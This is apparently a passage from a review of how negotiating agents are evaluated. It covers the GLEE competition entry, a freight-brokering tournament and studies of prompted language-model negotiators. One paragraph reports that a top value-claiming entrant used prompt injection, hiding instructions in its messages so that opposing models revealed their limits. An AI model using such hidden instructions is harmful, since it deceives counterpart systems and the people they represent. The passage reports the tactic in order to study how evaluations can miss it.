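One developer has published results for the same agent against both scripts and live opponents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an entry to the GLEE Competition, in which agents play three kinds of economic game against a shared pool of people and AI systems. In the bargaining game, two players divide a sum of money, and delay may cost them part of it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a product. They may not know what it is worth to each other, and delay costs nothing. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good advises a buyer who doesn't.

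The agent chooses its moves using formulas from economics and automated negotiation, and a language model writes the accompanying messages. For price negotiation, it uses Faratin's concession formula with β = 0.85, which makes it a mild Boulware negotiator. It also estimates hidden facts about its opponent, such as the opponent's patience or how reliable a seller's advice is, and adjusts its moves accordingly.

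Arnold wrote 11 synthetic opponents, including a hardliner, a tit-for-tat player, one that concedes only near the deadline, one that makes random offers and one that imitates a typical language model. The agent played each of them 400 times in each kind of game, for 13,200 games in all. In bargaining, the agent's median score ranged from 0.002 against the hardliner to 0.478 against an opponent that plays by economic theory.

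The only negative median was −1.0, against the hardliner in negotiation, where −1 is the score for no deal. This is little evidence about the agent's skill, because each trial drew the two sides' values at random and the agent could rarely profit by accepting the hardliner's fixed demand. Similarly, the average negotiation score was negative against ten of the 11 opponents because about half the trials had no zone of agreement. Arnold reports payoffs rather than losses, and the loss would be zero when the agent walks away from a game with no possible deal, since that is the best reply.

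To see what the opponent modelling contributed, Arnold replaced the estimates with fixed assumptions and replayed the same games.

| Game | Average score with opponent modelling | Without it | Peak live rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.238 | 0.234 | 1,996 |
| Negotiation | −0.251 | −0.262 | 2,131 |
| Persuasion | 0.269 | 0.312 | 1,942 |

Modelling the opponent made almost no difference in bargaining and negotiation. The agent could do about as well against these scripts without working out which one it was facing, so its scores aren't evidence that it can tell what kind of opponent it has. Arnold made the estimates of the opponent change slowly, which would have limited both their benefit and their harm.

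In persuasion, the agent scored higher without its model of trust. Arnold attributes this to the model's caution, which protects the agent from deceptive sellers but lowers its score against benign ones, and most of the synthetic opponents were benign. But removing the model raised the average score against all 11 opponents, including one that bluffs about half its bad products and a hardliner that recommends everything it sells. The caution may still have helped in live play, where Arnold didn't test it separately.

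The agent finished 55th of 198 teams. The live ratings adjust for opponents' strength and put the middle of the field at 2,000. The agent's peak rating was above that in negotiation and slightly below it in the other two games. Its scores against scripts are lowest in negotiation, but mostly because of trials where no deal was possible, so they don't contradict the live ratings, though they don't confirm them either. To find out whether scores against scripts predict live ratings, someone would have to run many of the 198 entries against the same scripts.

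### Why optimal policies lost to live opponents

Several policies that were optimal in theory lost money in live games because Arnold had derived them for opponents that behaved differently. In persuasion, suppose a product costs 60 and is equally likely to be good, and worth 80, or bad, and worth 20. In theory, the seller can recommend all the good products and half the bad ones. Two thirds of the recommended products are then good, so they are worth 60 on average and a buyer loses nothing by following the advice.

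That calculation assumes a buyer with no memory. Live buyers who caught a single bluff bought less for the rest of the game, and the seller lost more from this than the bluff had earned. Arnold then stopped the agent from bluffing in the first three rounds and made it bluff less in later rounds.

As a buyer, the agent made the reverse mistake of going back to sellers it had stopped trusting. It reasoned correctly that the quality of each product was independent of the last, but the seller's honesty was correlated from one sale to the next. In 102 live games, only 4.2 per cent of the products it bought from these distrusted sellers were good, compared with 76.3 per cent of those it bought from trusted sellers.

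In bargaining, the agent read too much into a single offer. Economic theory gives the player making an offer this share of the money when there is no deadline:

share = (1 − opponent's discount factor) ÷ (1 − own discount factor × opponent's discount factor)

One unusual offer raised the agent's estimate of its opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. For an agent whose own factor is 0.9, the formula then reduces its demand from 69 to 47 per cent of the money. The opponents that caused these jumps were erratic, so they might have accepted the original demand. Arnold made the agent change its estimate more gradually.

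Other failures came from the rules of the game. Games with no stated limit ended at around round 99 or 100, so an agent willing to hold out forever got nothing. Price negotiations had no penalty for delay, so in theory the agent had no reason to settle, but opponents walked away from stalled talks. The agent now accepts a profitable offer once the offers stop improving.

Arnold turned several of these live encounters into new synthetic opponents and used them to check the repairs. This is a good way to make scripts more realistic, and it partly answers the objection that they are unlike real counterparts. But the final scores against these opponents are less informative, because the agent had already been adjusted to deal with them. A fair test would use live behaviour that the developer hadn't yet seen.

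### Rivals for the same deal

A counterpart may also be able to trade with someone else, which none of the four scripts allows for. In the running example, waiting until round five is the best reply only if nobody else wants the good. If a rival buyer will pay 70 in round three, a buyer that waits gets nothing. To get the good, the buyer has to outbid the rival or close earlier, and it can gain at most about 24.

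The freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, who work for a company that develops freight-brokering software, shows how much this can matter. Nine programs played both shippers, who buy transport, and carriers, who sell it. Two followed handwritten rules, one searched over possible opponents, and two calculated the offer with the highest expected value. Two others learned to imitate one of the calculating programs, and the last two trained by reinforcement learning.

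Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, with six moves for each side. A matching procedure then selected which agreed deals went ahead, giving priority to cheap carriers and high-paying shippers and allowing each participant at most one deal. The researchers ran 400 negotiations with all nine programs on both sides. They ran another 432 with only seven carriers and 432 with seven shippers, rotating through all 36 ways to leave out two programs.

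The first reinforcement-learning program had trained against one opponent at a time, and its reward depended on the price of any deal it closed. As a carrier, it got a match in 62 per cent of the balanced negotiations. When carriers were scarce, its match rate rose to 84 per cent and it earned more than any of the eight rival programs. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16 per cent. It had never learned that a shipper could agree to its price and then choose a cheaper carrier.

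The first reinforcement-learning program's earnings fell less than its match rate. It averaged 41 dollars a negotiation when shippers were scarce, down from 90 in the balanced market, but still came fifth of nine because the few deals it kept were profitable. The second reinforcement-learning program had trained with rivals present and kept a match rate above 91 per cent as a carrier in all three markets. One of the handwritten programs did the same with no training, so practice with rivals may not explain the second program's high match rate.

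The collapse shows what happens when a test leaves out competition. It isn't evidence about opponents that learn, because none of the nine programs changed during the tournament. Scripts can include competition too. For example, an evaluator can add a second scripted buyer, choose the round in which it closes, and still compute the best reply.

The tournament also complicates MiCRO's lesson that opponent modelling adds little. Programs that modelled their opponents or had learned from data led the carrier rankings, and the handwritten programs came last in the balanced market. But two of the strongest carrier programs, one that calculates and one that imitates, ranked seventh and eighth as shippers in that market.

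The nine language models played in a smaller version of this market, where they lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. Against the weakest program, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and four were unclear. Two of the four wins went to models that scored well mainly by failing to complete deals. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and each had only one prompt.

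### Persuasion and play between language models

A script that reads only numbers doesn't respond to charm, threats or deception in a message. How much this matters depends on the game. Arnold sorted the GLEE agent's messages by the moral value they appealed to. In the persuasion game, buyers bought after 65.8 per cent of messages that appealed to loyalty and 30.9 per cent of those that appealed to care. Half the care messages were honest warnings not to buy, and among sales pitches alone the gap narrowed to 18.6 percentage points. In price negotiation, opponents accepted between 2.8 and 5.1 per cent of offers, depending on the value invoked, and the differences could be due to chance. The agent chose its appeals according to what had worked before, so none of these figures proves that the wording caused the result.

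Numeric tests may therefore lose little when price is the only issue, but there is contrary evidence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supply-chain study, found that restricting models to numeric offers shifted surplus from some companies' models to others', so a model could rank differently in a purely numeric test than in conversation.

The largest body of evidence on conversation comes from a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations among these agents, over a tenancy, a job and the price of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts. Another language model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

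Warm agents reached deals more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, this earned them more points overall, although they got less from each completed deal. Dominant agents got more from each completed deal but created less value for the two sides together. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

A price script can reproduce only part of this pattern. It rewards firmness when the seller is about to concede and punishes it when the seller is a hardliner, but it never gives a friendly buyer a deal that it would refuse an unfriendly one. A warm agent might therefore show a loss against scripts but make up for it in live play by avoiding breakdowns. The warm prompts may instead have produced better offers, and tone may have had nothing to do with the extra deals. An evaluator could test these explanations by sending a language-model seller the same sequence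 of prices twice, once with friendly messages and once with neutral ones.

The entrant that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other model obeys them. It got opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then pressed them towards those terms. Opponents rated the experience so poorly that the agent fell into the bottom 4 per cent on that measure, which ruined its overall ranking. A script that reads only prices can neither carry out such an attack nor fall for one, so an agent that loses nothing to any script may still be easy to exploit this way.

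The overall winner planned in detail before negotiating and guarded its plans against opponents. It closed 81 per cent of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how its opponents felt afterwards, so it didn't have to accept a poor result to leave a good impression.

Play between different models broadly fits the findings from fixed opponents, since *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that stronger models took more from weaker partners. The study ranked models by their Elo rating on LMArena, where people vote on competing answers, and had them divide items, bargain over treaties and allocate a shared budget. Play shifted from fair to exploitative among models at the current frontier. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other games. Under strong competition, results didn't improve steadily with capability.

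Results from negotiations between two models can't show whether the stronger one bargained better or the weaker one was more generous. The same study also compared models by capability, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the company behind a model was a better predictor of who gained surplus than the model's capability rank. The level of patience set in the prompt had the strongest influence on the split in that study, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. A deploying firm can change that level by editing the prompt, so an apparent difference between models may partly be a difference in their instructions.

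The Gemini agents in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* learned little from repeated play. If other language models are similar, a script that never learns may be closer to a current language model than to an experienced human buyer.

The missing experiment is to run the same models, with the same prompts, against both scripts and each other. Qwen3-Max, for example, kept little of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagship models. If it also sold too cheaply to a scripted buyer whose limit and concession rule were known, its own bargaining would be at least part of the problem. If it lost almost nothing to a range of scripted buyers, the cause would more likely be something those buyers lacked, such as persuasive messages or the ability to change tactics.
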